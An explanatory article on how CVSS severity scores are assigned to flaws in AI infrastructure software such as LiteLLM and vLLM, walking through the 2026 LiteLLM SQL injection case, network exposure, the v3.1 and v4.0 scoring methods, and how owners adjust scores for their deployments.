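# Severity scores for AI infrastructure vulnerabilities: how CVSS ratings are assigned and what they miss about exposure

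## Vulnerability records, severity and exposure in AI infrastructure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public standard for rating software flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Scores of 9.0 or more are labelled "Critical". Software makers, public databases and scanning tools show these scores with the flaws they list, and many organisations use them to decide what to patch first. The published score is usually the base score, which an assessor calculates from the properties of the flaw, assuming a reasonable worst case for how people run the software. It therefore doesn't reflect the conditions on any particular machine.

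A vulnerability in AI software has the same CVSS base score wherever the software runs. The score is the same for a model server that a developer starts on a laptop for an afternoon as for the same release that a company puts on the open internet for its customers.

### The software and what it holds

"AI infrastructure" here means the programs that run models and connect them to users, not the models themselves. The main examples are six open-source tools.

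| Kind of tool | Examples | What it does | What it typically holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | vLLM, LMDeploy, Ollama | Loads a model into memory and answers requests to it | Graphics processors, model weights, users' prompts |
| Cluster scheduler | Ray | Spreads training and other heavy computing over many machines | The processors of a whole cluster, data sets, cloud credentials |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Passes requests to many model providers through one interface | Keys to the providers' paid services, usage records |
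| Workflow builder | Langflow | Lets people assemble applications from models, tools and data sources on a screen | Keys to every connected service, prompts, custom code |

An intruder can use stolen processor time immediately and use stolen credentials to get into other accounts. Some AI infrastructure tools also rely on a private network for protection. According to vLLM's *Security* documentation, traffic between the machines of a multi-machine installation is insecure by default, and the operator has to isolate it. Ray has had an option to require a login token since version 2.52.0, according to *CVE-2023-48022*, GCVE's entry on an older flaw.

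### One flaw, from discovery to patch deadline

A 2026 flaw in LiteLLM went through every stage from a researcher's discovery to a government deadline. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company, give its account in *Security Update*. The report came in through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Staff reviewed the report, fixed the code and released a stable version before publishing an advisory, a public notice of the flaw and its remedy, so users had a patch to install on the day they learned of the problem. Some projects have a standing team for this work. At vLLM, one group triages reports, coordinates the fix and drafts advisories, which the project publishes through GitHub, according to its *Vulnerability Management* page.

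The LiteLLM gateway had a SQL injection flaw, a long-known type of vulnerability. When a caller presented an access key, the gateway inserted the caller's text directly into a database query instead of passing it as separate data. Someone without an account could read the gateway's database, and perhaps change it, and thereby gain access to the credentials it manages. OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source packages, credits Tencent YunDing Security Lab with the discovery and is dated 24 April 2026.

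The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each known flaw a unique identifier, so that people have a common label for it, and a public entry, the CVE record. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers and write the records. The CNA is often the software's maker, but for LiteLLM it was GitHub. The CVE Program's official record, *LiteLLM* (2026), shows that GitHub reserved CVE-2026-42208 on 25 April, about thirteen hours after the time on OSV's entry, and published the record on 8 May.

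Whether a flaw gets a CVE record is partly a matter of judgement. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The current version took effect in August, after the LiteLLM case. A CNA may not base its decision solely on the fact that the product is AI. It should count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability if the setting allows direct exploitation, but it may exclude a default that the maker has documented consistently and that is widely known. One CNA could therefore issue a record for a tool that ships without a login where another would decline. The rules require a record to include an affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description and a public reference, but not a CVSS score.

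GitHub supplied a score anyway, 9.3 under version 4.0 of the standard. It also supplied the vector string, the compact list of values behind the number, in which "AV:N" stands for an attack over the network. Red Hat, a maker of business software, added a score of 9.8 under the older version 3.1. Both assessments describe an easy remote attack that needs no account and no help from a victim, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scores differ because the two versions calculate them differently. Red Hat could add to GitHub's record because the program authorises some outside organisations, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* calls Authorized Data Publishers, to enrich records after publication. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also used this right, adding that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, that they could automate the attack and that its technical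 impact was total.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where many readers find these records. NIST adds its own scores and product data to some records, but to fewer since a policy change in 2026. In May, NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* page showed GitHub's score of 9.3 and a note that NIST had not yet provided its own assessment.

Owners usually get alerts from a scanner, a program that lists the software on a machine and compares the list with vulnerability databases. OSV's entry names fifteen releases of LiteLLM, from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. If one of them is installed, the scanner raises an alert and attaches the published score. A simple scanner like this matches only the name and version number, and does not check whether LiteLLM is running or who can connect to it.

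Most owners set their own patch deadlines, but US federal agencies have to meet CISA's. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 8 May, the day GitHub published the CVE record, and set a deadline of 11 May. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) dates the first exploitation to the end of April, days after the flaw became public, so an owner who waited for the CVE record would have been alerted only after the attacks began.

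CISA has since changed how it sets these deadlines. In a directive of 10 June, CISA (2026) told agencies to give priority to high-risk flaws and to defer the rest. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the text of that directive, makes urgency depend on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

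The time limits range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Taking a system off the internet can change its limit. Garrity, a writer at the security firm VulnCheck, says agencies must meet the new limits within 180 days of the directive. That period ends on 7 December 2026.

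None of the four questions uses a CVSS score. CISA publishes answers to three of them for every CVE, and all three answers for LiteLLM are at the urgent end. The agency that runs the software has to answer the fourth question, about exposure, because CISA cannot know where each agency has deployed it.

### Severity, exposure and risk

Severity, which a base score measures, is how much harm exploiting a flaw would do and how hard the flaw is to exploit, apart from any particular deployment. Exposure is whether an attacker can reach the flaw in a given deployment. Risk combines the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in a particular organisation's deployment with the harm that would follow for that organisation. SSVC, CISA's decision method for patching, addresses risk in this sense, since CISA's guide ranks flaws by what exploitation would do to the organisation.

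LiteLLM's developers, Dholakia and Jaffer, make a similar distinction. They write that the practical impact of their flaw depends on the configuration, the network exposure, and the database's permissions and contents. In a test deployment with an empty database and a production deployment with a database full of keys to paid services, the flaw has the same severity but poses very different risks, even if both deployments are exposed to the internet.

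How exposed an installed copy is depends first on its bind address, the network address on which the server listens for connections. Suppose a company is considering three places to run LiteLLM 1.83.6, a vulnerable version.

If the server listens on 127.0.0.1, an address that every computer reserves for itself, only programs on the same machine can connect. An attacker would first need access to the machine, or to another program there that forwards traffic to the server. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, which covers another inference server, recommends listening on 127.0.0.1 when an operator needs only local access.

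On a private subnet, the server has an address such as 10.0.0.5, to which routers on the public internet do not forward traffic. Colleagues and other servers on the network can connect, and so can an intruder who has taken over any of their machines. Security teams often treat the edge of the private network as the boundary between internal and external access. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a detection rule for monitoring software, treats the private address ranges as internal and looks for connections to an Ollama server from outside them.

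Setting the address to 0.0.0.0 makes the server listen on every network connection the machine has. If one of those connections has a public address and no firewall blocks the traffic, anyone on the internet can send the gateway a request, which is the worst case that the 9.8 score assumes. On a laptop behind a home router, the same setting would normally expose the server only to devices on the home network.

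Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, which limits connections to the same machine, but one environment variable can change this. The project's instructions for Mac and Linux use 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections on all network interfaces, as the example value. They also explain how to leave the server on 127.0.0.1 and forward outside traffic to it through a web proxy such as Nginx or a tunnelling service such as ngrok. In that case, an owner who checks only the bind address will still see 127.0.0.1 and can't tell that the service is reachable from outside.

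vLLM can mislead its owner in a different way. It relies on a component of the PyTorch library that may open a port of its own, and by default that port listens on every network connection, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. The project's documentation therefore recommends a firewall that blocks everything except the port meant for users. An access key is a weaker defence than it looks, because vLLM's key protects only part of the server's interface. Other functions on the same port, including some that run the model or pause it, answer anyone who can connect.

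### Reaching the server and reaching the flaw

All of this concerns network reachability, which is whether an attacker can open a connection to the vulnerable service. Many attacks on AI tools don't need that connection. They depend on input reachability, which is whether data chosen by the attacker reaches the vulnerable code, even through a trusted front end. A model server is built to process input from strangers, so a login page in front of it limits who can send prompts and images, but the server still processes whatever those users send.

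A second flaw from 2026, in vLLM, depends on this kind of input. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page describes an attack that starts with a crafted video link in a request to the model and can end with the attacker running code on the server. Red Hat rates the flaw Critical. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22778*, the Croatian computer emergency team's copy of the record, lists a base score of 9.8, a network attack vector and no login requirement.

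Suppose the company builds a chat site that passes customers' messages to LiteLLM, which passes them to vLLM. Both servers are on the private subnet, and both run versions with flaws rated 9.8. An attacker with an ordinary customer account could reach only the vLLM flaw. The LiteLLM flaw is in the access key check, and the site presents its own key, so nothing a customer types reaches the flawed code. But if the site accepts video links and LiteLLM forwards them, the attacker's link passes through two trusted programs to the vulnerable code in vLLM.

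Small configuration changes can alter exposure without moving any server. If the site accepted only text, an attacker could not submit the video link. vLLM also lets its operator limit the web domains from which it fetches media, which narrows the choice of files an attacker can deliver. For the LiteLLM flaw, OSV's entry gives a temporary workaround for owners who cannot upgrade immediately. They can turn off error logs, which stops an outsider's text from reaching the query, although the flaw remains in the code.

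Input can also reach a server that accepts no connections from other machines. For example, an Ollama server running only for local use on a laptop still opens the model files its owner downloads from the internet. If the code that reads those files had a flaw, whoever wrote one of the files could exploit it.

A scanner that uses CVSS 3.1 would show "9.8 Critical" for both of the company's flaws, even if the affected versions were on a laptop with no network connection. The score rates the severity of the flaw, so the owner of a particular deployment still has to find out whether an attacker could reach it.

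## How a CVSS base score is calculated

The 9.8 that a scanner would show for both of the company's flaws is a CVSS version 3.1 score. In that version, which FIRST released in 2019, an assessor picks a value for each of eight metrics, a fixed table turns the values into numbers, and an equation combines the numbers into the score. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, has more metrics and takes its scores from a table that FIRST built from experts' opinions.

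Readers will see both versions because organisations have adopted version 4.0 at different speeds. NVD says it uses version 3.1 when it adds its own assessments to records, while GitHub scored the LiteLLM flaw under version 4.0.

### The eight metrics of version 3.1

Four metrics describe how hard a flaw is to exploit and three describe the damage. The eighth metric, Scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the resources the vulnerable software controls. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a report for NIST, lists the weight of each metric value.

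| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker can strike at will or needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
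| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (selects the equation) |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness or service the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

"Adjacent" means the attacker must be on the same local network. "Local" means the attack works through the ability to read, write or run something on the machine, rather than over a network. Low privileges are those of an ordinary user, and High privileges are those of an administrator. If Scope is Changed, the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5.

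Only one combination of values produces a score of 9.8, so the LiteLLM and vLLM flaws, which both have that score, share the same vector. The attack vector is Network, the attack complexity is Low, and the attacker needs no privileges and no user interaction. Scope is Unchanged, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High. In January 2021 this was the most common vector in NVD, where Mell and colleagues counted it on 9,979 of 73,446 records with version 3.1 scores, or about 14 per cent.

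### From eight values to 9.8

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives one set of formulas for each value of Scope. When Scope is Unchanged, the calculation is:

- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined loss
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero however easy the attack.

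For the vector above, all three kinds of loss are High, so each bracket in the first line is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. The product of the three brackets is 0.085, so the combined loss is 1 − 0.085 = 0.915 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Impact and exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

When Scope is Changed, the impact formula becomes 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)^15, and the equation multiplies the final sum by 1.08. The same flaw would then come to 10.73, above the maximum of 10, so its score would be 10.

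Both versions of CVSS use the same labels for ranges of scores: None for 0, Low for 0.1 to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical for 9.0 to 10.

Because of the first line of the calculation, each additional kind of loss raises the score by less than the one before. An easy remote attack that causes a total loss of confidentiality and no other loss scores 7.5. Adding a total loss of integrity raises the score to 9.1, and adding a total loss of availability raises it to 9.8. If a gateway flaw let anyone read every stored key but change nothing, and the assessor recorded only the loss of confidentiality, it would score 7.5. That is more than two points below the LiteLLM flaw, even though the keys may be the most valuable thing on the server.

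### Changing only the attack vector

Attack Vector is the base metric closest to network reachability. Here is the 9.8 vector again with only that metric varied.

| Attack Vector | Weight | Impact | Exploitability | Base score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.85 | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Adjacent | 0.62 | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Local | 0.55 | 5.87 | 2.52 | 8.4 | High |
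| Physical | 0.2 | 5.87 | 0.91 | 6.8 | Medium |

A flaw that anyone on the internet could attack scores only 1.4 points higher than one that requires existing access to the machine, although the number of people who could attempt the two attacks might differ by a factor of millions.

The gap is small because the equation adds impact to exploitability. Exploitability falls by about a third between Network and Local, but the impact score of 5.87 does not change. A flaw that causes total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 6.0 even when every exploitability metric is at its least severe value. If the equation multiplied the two parts, as simple risk formulas multiply likelihood by harm, a flaw that almost nobody could exploit would score close to zero.

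### How FIRST arrived at the equation

According to Mell and colleagues, the volunteer group that maintains CVSS for FIRST produced the equation in 2014 and 2015. The group took a set of real vulnerabilities, wrote a vector for each, and labelled each vector on a five-step scale from Low to Critical. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put every labelled vector in the right score band. Because there were five labels but only four bands above zero, the mathematicians had to decide for themselves where the two middle labels belonged.

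The group couldn't find an equation that satisfied all the labels, so it accepted what it called an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5, the furthest that any hand-labelled vector's score falls outside its band. For instance, a vector labelled High that scores 9.3 is 0.4 above the top of the High band.

The weights, such as 0.62 for an adjacent attack, come from curve-fitting rather than measurement. The specification doesn't explain the constants or the 15th power, and Mell and colleagues say there may be no explanation. The specification also omits the data an outsider would need to repeat the curve-fitting.

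### Testing the equation against its makers

Mell and colleagues tested whether the equation reproduces expert opinion, as it was meant to. They gave 12 members of the CVSS group the 66 vectors that covered 90 per cent of the scored records in NVD. A program showed each expert two vectors at a time, and the expert marked one as equal to the other in severity, or as less, much less, more or much more severe. The experts were to judge severity apart from any particular installation and ignore the existing CVSS scores. They took three and a half hours on average.

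A voting procedure merged the 12 rankings into one, which sorted the 66 vectors into 16 levels of severity. The researchers then fitted scores that followed this ranking and stayed as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. For 65 of the 66 vectors, the CVSS score fell in the severity band that the experts' ranking implied. The exception was an attack from the local network by someone with administrator rights, which has a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium) and a fitted score of 7.2 (High).

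This is good agreement, though the method somewhat favours the equation, because many sets of scores fit a given ranking and the researchers deliberately chose one close to the CVSS scores. The result means that small adjustments would bring CVSS into line with the experts' ranking. It doesn't show that the experts would have come up with 9.8 or 8.4 on their own. The ranking still limited how closely the chosen scores could match CVSS, because vectors that the experts ranked as equal had to receive the same score, and the largest such group had 12 vectors.

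The merged ranking also hides much disagreement among the experts. A typical pair differed on 22.5 per cent of comparisons, and on 14.4 per cent they put the two vectors in opposite orders. One expert had done the exercise backwards, which the researchers noticed and corrected. Another repeated the exercise and contradicted their own first answers on 27.9 per cent of comparisons. The experts were ranking finished vectors, so these figures do not measure whether assessors would give the same vector to the same flaw.

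The larger limit is that the researchers compared the equation with the opinions of experts from the group that maintains CVSS. Those experts saw combinations of metric values, with no record of attacks or losses. If the group as a whole overrates some kind of flaw, the equation will overrate it too and still pass the test. The study is evidence that version 3.1 captures its maintainers' opinions about common vectors, but it didn't examine whether flaws with higher scores do more harm. It also didn't test the other 2,430 vectors that have a score above zero.

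### The objection to the arithmetic

Attack Vector has four values that can be ranked by severity. Other things being equal, a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet is worse than one that requires physical access to the machine, but the ranking doesn't show how much worse. Statisticians call this kind of scale ordinal, and adding or multiplying positions on it has no clear meaning.

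CVSS version 3.1 assigns numeric weights to ranked categories and combines them in a formula, although a ranking doesn't show how far apart the categories are. For attack vector, the weights make the step from Network to Adjacent (0.23) more than three times as large as the step from Adjacent to Local (0.07). The weights also put unrelated metrics on a common scale. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) objects to both the spacing and the common scale. As Mell and colleagues summarize the argument, the specification justifies neither the numbers nor the formula, which therefore implies claims like "faster + fastest = 6".

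Adjacent, Low privileges and Required interaction, for example, all have a weight of 0.62. A flaw with total impact therefore scores 8.8 whether the attacker has to be on the same network, the attacker needs an ordinary account, or a victim has to click on something. These obstacles are quite different for the company with the chat site, which gives accounts to customers and keeps outsiders off its subnet.

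The choice of weights can also change which of two flaws scores higher. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a computer once its owner opens a malicious model file scores 7.8, as a Local attack that requires interaction. A flaw that lets anyone on the network read all of a server's data, but do nothing else, scores 7.5. If the weight for Local were 0.45 instead of 0.55, the model-file flaw would score 7.4 and rank below the other. The lower weight would fit the definition of "Local" equally well, and it would keep the four attack vectors in the same order, because 0.45 is still between the weights for Adjacent and Physical.

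Spring was also the second author of the NIST report, in which Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases. They argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws, because people can check a ranking against expert opinion without explaining how the equation works. On that view, a security team can put a flaw scored 9.8 ahead of one scored 7.5, but it has no basis for calling a 9.8 twice as severe as a 4.9 or for reporting that the average score across its servers fell by 12 per cent.

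CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the inputs and outputs of a patching decision should both be qualitative rather than numerical. Its *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, part of the documentation for SSVC, treats the tolerance of 0.5 as a margin of error around every score, so that an 8.9 would be 60 per cent High and 40 per cent Critical. That reading looks mistaken, because Mell and colleagues say explicitly that the acceptable deviation is not a margin of error and measures only how far the worst-fitting vector falls outside its band. CERT/CC is still right that a sharp line between 8.9 and 9.0 suggests more precision than the method has.

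### What version 4.0 asks the assessor

Version 4.0 has eleven base metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification, defines them, and most have a counterpart in version 3.1.

| Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Attack Vector | Same four values |
| Attack Complexity | Attack Complexity, Attack Requirements (AT) | One metric split into two |
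| Privileges Required | Privileges Required | Same three values |
| User Interaction | User Interaction | "Required" split into Passive and Active |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | The same three for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and again for subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | Separate ratings for damage elsewhere |
| Scope | None | Removed |

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains why Attack Complexity was split. In version 3.1, the value High covered two different obstacles. One was a defence the attacker has to defeat, such as address space randomisation, which shuffles where a program keeps things in memory. The other was a circumstance that has to be right, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if two events happen in a particular order. Both lowered the score by the same amount, although an attacker can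 often win a race by retrying, while getting past a memory defence takes engineering work. Version 4.0 counts defences under Attack Complexity and circumstances under Attack Requirements.

The User Interaction metric now separates a victim who visits an altered web page (Passive) from one who deliberately imports a file or dismisses a warning (Active). Loading a malicious model file into a server would probably count as Active. The attack vector for such a flaw would normally be Local, even if the attacker is remote, because the attacker depends on someone else to open the file.

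CVSS 4.0 rates damage to subsequent systems, those beyond the vulnerable one, separately. These ratings replace Scope, which could record only whether damage crossed a boundary. For an AI gateway, an assessor has to decide whether a thief's use of the keys stored there counts as damage to the gateway, to the accounts behind it, or to both. If an easy remote attack takes over the gateway completely, that decision can raise the score from 9.3 to 10.

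### How FIRST made the version 4.0 scores

Version 4.0 allows about 15 million vectors when the threat and environmental metrics are included, but only 101 scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. According to the FIRST guide, the maintainers wanted experts to rank severity directly, but 15 million vectors were too many for volunteers to sort. So they wrote rules that group the vectors into 270 sets, each meant to hold vectors of similar severity, and asked experts to compare the sets.

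FIRST ranked the sets from these comparisons using the Elo system, which rates chess players from the results of their games. Each comparison counted as a match, and the set that the expert judged more severe won. A set gains points by winning, and gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. The gap in points between two sets predicts how often an expert would call the higher-rated one more severe. In chess, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent. FIRST tried different settings for the algorithm and considers the resulting order stable.

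FIRST still had to divide the ranked list into the four severity labels. It wanted the labels to keep roughly the meaning they had in version 3, so it asked the maintainers, a group of more than 30 people, to mark the three boundaries, such as the one between High and Critical. Five did, and FIRST averaged their choices.

In the last main step, FIRST fitted the sets in each band into the scores available there. Critical has 11 possible scores, High has 20, Medium 30 and Low 39. A clustering algorithm merged the sets with the closest Elo points until they fitted. FIRST did this separately for each band, so a difference of 0.1 among Critical flaws may reflect a larger or smaller difference in expert opinion than 0.1 among Medium ones.

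### Tracing one vector to 9.3

The version 4.0 equivalent of the 9.8 vector describes a network attack of Low complexity, with None for attack requirements, privileges and user interaction. All three impacts on the vulnerable system are High, and all three on subsequent systems are None. Under the rules in the FIRST specification, a calculator finds the vector's set by sorting the metrics into groups and giving each group a level, where 0 is the most severe.

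| Group | Metrics | Possible levels | Level for this vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | Attack Vector, Privileges Required, User Interaction | 3 | 0: network attack, no account, no victim's help |
| EQ2 | Attack Complexity, Attack Requirements | 2 | 0: no obstacles |
| EQ3 and EQ6 | Impact on the vulnerable system, and how much its owner depends on it | 5 | 0 and 0: high impact, importance assumed high |
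| EQ4 | Impact on subsequent systems | 3 | 2: no high impact |
| EQ5 | Exploit Maturity | 3 | 0: attacks assumed |

Multiplying the numbers of levels (3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3) gives the 270 sets. A published base score can fall in only 36 of them, because it leaves the threat and environmental metrics at their worst-case defaults.

The levels, written in order from EQ1 to EQ6, form the code 000200. FIRST publishes the score for every code in a lookup file that comes with its calculator. The entry for 000200 is 9.3, the same score GitHub gave the LiteLLM flaw.

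The entry is strictly the score for the most severe vector in the set, and the calculator deducts a small amount for less severe ones. It counts how many steps a vector is below the top of its set, then scales the deduction to the gap between the set's score and the scores of the sets just below. The vector here is three steps down because it has no impact on subsequent systems, while the top of its set has low impact. But EQ4 has no level below 2, so there is no gap to measure and the calculator leaves EQ4 out of the deduction. The score is therefore 9.3 whether the impact on subsequent systems is low or none.

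Changing the attack vector to Adjacent moves the flaw to the middle level of EQ1, where it scores 8.7. Local is one step lower within the same level and scores 8.6. A flaw that can be attacked from the internet therefore scores 0.7 points higher than one that must be attacked from inside the machine, half the difference in version 3.1.

### How far version 4.0 meets the objection

The new method removes the feature that Spring and colleagues criticised most directly. Metric values no longer have individual weights, and the calculation no longer multiplies an attack vector by a privilege level. The main ordering comes from people who compared whole sets of vectors, and a gap between Elo ratings has a definite meaning as a prediction of experts' judgements. FIRST has also described the procedure step by step, in more detail than it did for version 3.

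Some of the old difficulty remains because the deduction within a set treats all steps as the same size, so a fall from High to Low confidentiality counts the same as a fall from Low to None. FIRST defends this by arguing that the deductions should be no larger than the experts' own uncertainty about the order. In the examples above, the deductions are 0.1 or zero.

The grouping rules matter more, because FIRST fixed them before the experts compared any vectors. Three vectors tie as the most severe in the middle level of EQ1: an attack from the same network, a remote attack by someone with an ordinary account, and a remote attack that needs a victim's passive help. With everything else equal, all three score 8.7. Version 3.1 gave nearly the same three obstacles a weight of 0.62 each. Version 4.0 makes them equal by rule, and the experts couldn't disagree because they never compared vectors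 within the same set.

The boundaries between severity bands have the least evidence behind them, since they are the average of five people's choices. Yet many organisations set patch deadlines by severity label, so a flaw that scores just above the boundary between High and Critical may have a deadline of days rather than the weeks allowed for one just below it.

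## What the base score assumes about deployment, and how far it can be adjusted

Every base score rates a flaw in an assumed deployment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets the rules for what to assume, and most of them raise the score. An owner can replace the assumptions with facts about a real machine and recalculate, but a score of 9.3 falls by less than a point if the only change is that outsiders cannot connect to the server.

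### The imagined deployment

Assessors start from a reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a 2026 manual for organisations that receive scores from others, describes this as a plausible, high-impact attack on the product as people typically deploy it, rather than the worst case anyone could imagine. For an AI gateway, that would probably mean a server on the open internet with working keys in its database.

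If an attack needs a particular configuration, the assessor assumes that the system has it. A flaw in an optional feature is therefore scored as if every owner had switched the feature on. The version 3.1 user guide (FIRST, 2019) limited this rule to reasonable configurations, excluding cases where an owner deliberately disables security features or uses a setting that the maker says never to use. The version 4.0 specification has the rule without that limit. It also has a metric, Attack Requirements, for deployment conditions that an attack depends on. Some assessors might record the optional feature there instead, which would lower a 9.3 only to 9.2.

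Because of the configuration rule, the base score also doesn't reflect the address a server listens on. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. A flaw in its web interface would still normally get the attack vector Network, since a single documented setting opens the server to other machines. vLLM's maintainers tell operators to isolate the traffic between the machines of a cluster, so an assessor who followed the 2019 guidance could treat exposing a cluster to the open internet as an unreasonable configuration. Even then, the attack vector would probably still be Network, because FIRST tells assessors in the version 3.1 specification to choose that value even if the attacker has to be inside the company's own network.

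Assessors assume that the attacker knows the product's default defences, including any built-in firewall. They leave out firewall filters and access lists that an owner has added, which belong in the environmental metrics.

The base score can also understate exposure because of how it treats logins. The Privileges Required metric records what access an attacker needs, but FIRST excludes how the attacker gets it, such as through a free trial account. A flaw that gives anyone with an ordinary account full control of a model server would normally score 8.7 under version 4.0, whether the server runs a public chat site where anyone can sign up or an internal tool with twenty users. FIRST makes an exception for self-service accounts if attackers can grant themselves privileges as part of the attack.

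The impact metrics measure how completely an attacker compromises a system, not how large it is. A total loss of availability is rated High both for Ollama on one laptop and for a Ray cluster that several research teams share. CVSS 4.0 has an optional metric, Value Density, that distinguishes systems with few resources from those with many, but it does not change the score.

Stored credentials raise a different problem, because much of the harm comes after the attack. FIRST tells assessors to count only outcomes that they are confident an attacker can achieve. One example in the user guide is a flaw that makes a web server reveal its administrator's password. The assessor counts a loss of confidentiality and stops there, because nothing in the description shows that the attacker has anywhere to use the password. By the same reasoning, a flaw that only revealed a gateway's keys would score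 8.7 under version 4.0, with nothing added for the bills a thief could run up on each account. (The user guide prints 8.8 for its password example, beside a vector that describes a loss of availability instead. Recalculation gives 8.7 for either kind of loss.)

The base score assumes that attackers already have a working exploit, because the calculator treats a flaw as attacked unless someone sets the Exploit Maturity metric. FIRST estimates that only three to five per cent of CVE records have known exploits, so this assumption is wrong for most flaws.

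### Libraries, and flaws with several scores

AI servers depend on third-party libraries, such as PyTorch or the code that decodes images and video. An assessor who scores a flaw in a library cannot know which programs use the library. In FIRST's example of a library that converts images, the assessor should assume that a program accepts images from untrusted sources over a network, passes them to the library without checking them, and runs the library with high privileges.

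When a flaw is in a library, the maker of each product that includes the library is supposed to reassess the flaw for that product. If the product opens only local files, the attack vector becomes Local. If the product never calls the faulty function, the score is 0. A simple scanner that finds the library inside an inference server would still show the library's score.

A flaw can also be harder to exploit on one platform than on another. Assessors may then publish several base scores, each with a note on where it applies, but if they publish only one, it must be the highest. Suppose a flaw in an inference server scores 9.8 under version 3.1 on an old operating system, but memory protections in a newer system raise the attack complexity to High and lower the score to 8.1. If assessors published only one score, owners of both systems would see 9.8.

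### Replacing the assumptions

Each base metric has a modified version that owners can set to match their deployment. For example, Modified Attack Vector (MAV) replaces the published attack vector in the calculation. FIRST allows owners to lower it from Network to Adjacent if they are highly confident that the system is on a secure network that cannot be reached from the internet. Owners can likewise set Exploit Maturity to reflect evidence about attacks.

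The table below shows adjustments to the version 4.0 score of 9.3 that GitHub gave the LiteLLM flaw. The scores come from the lookup table in Debian's *constants4.py*, a file in an open-source CVSS calculator, and from the procedure for small deductions in code by FIRST and Red Hat (2023).

| Deployment | Attacked, or not set | Proof of concept only | No exploit reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the internet | 9.3 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
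| Open, with a validated intrusion-prevention signature | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Behind a firewall (Adjacent) | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Reachable only from the machine itself (Local) | 8.6 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Behind a firewall, with a validated signature | 7.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Physical access needed | 7.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

An intrusion-prevention system inspects and blocks traffic that matches its signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. FIRST lets an owner raise the attack complexity to High if such a system protects the server and someone has checked that the signature for the attack works.

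The consumer guide gives the same figures for a firewall (8.7), local-only access (8.6) and a firewall with a signature (7.7). Its example of local access is a web server that listens on 127.0.0.1, which an administrator can use only by opening a remote desktop session on the machine. Ollama's default bind address matches this example unless a proxy or tunnel forwards outside traffic to the server.

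The change from 9.3 to 8.7 moves the flaw from Critical to High, which may matter a good deal in an organisation that sets deadlines by severity label. Further isolation lowers the score much less, since a server that accepts connections from everyone in a large company scores only 0.1 higher than one that accepts none from other machines.

### Why the firewall counts for so little

Changing Network to Adjacent lowers the flaw by one level in only one group of metrics, which also includes privileges and user interaction. The resulting 8.7 reflects experts' opinions about how severe an attack is when it faces one obstacle of this kind. The experts did not estimate how many people could attempt it.

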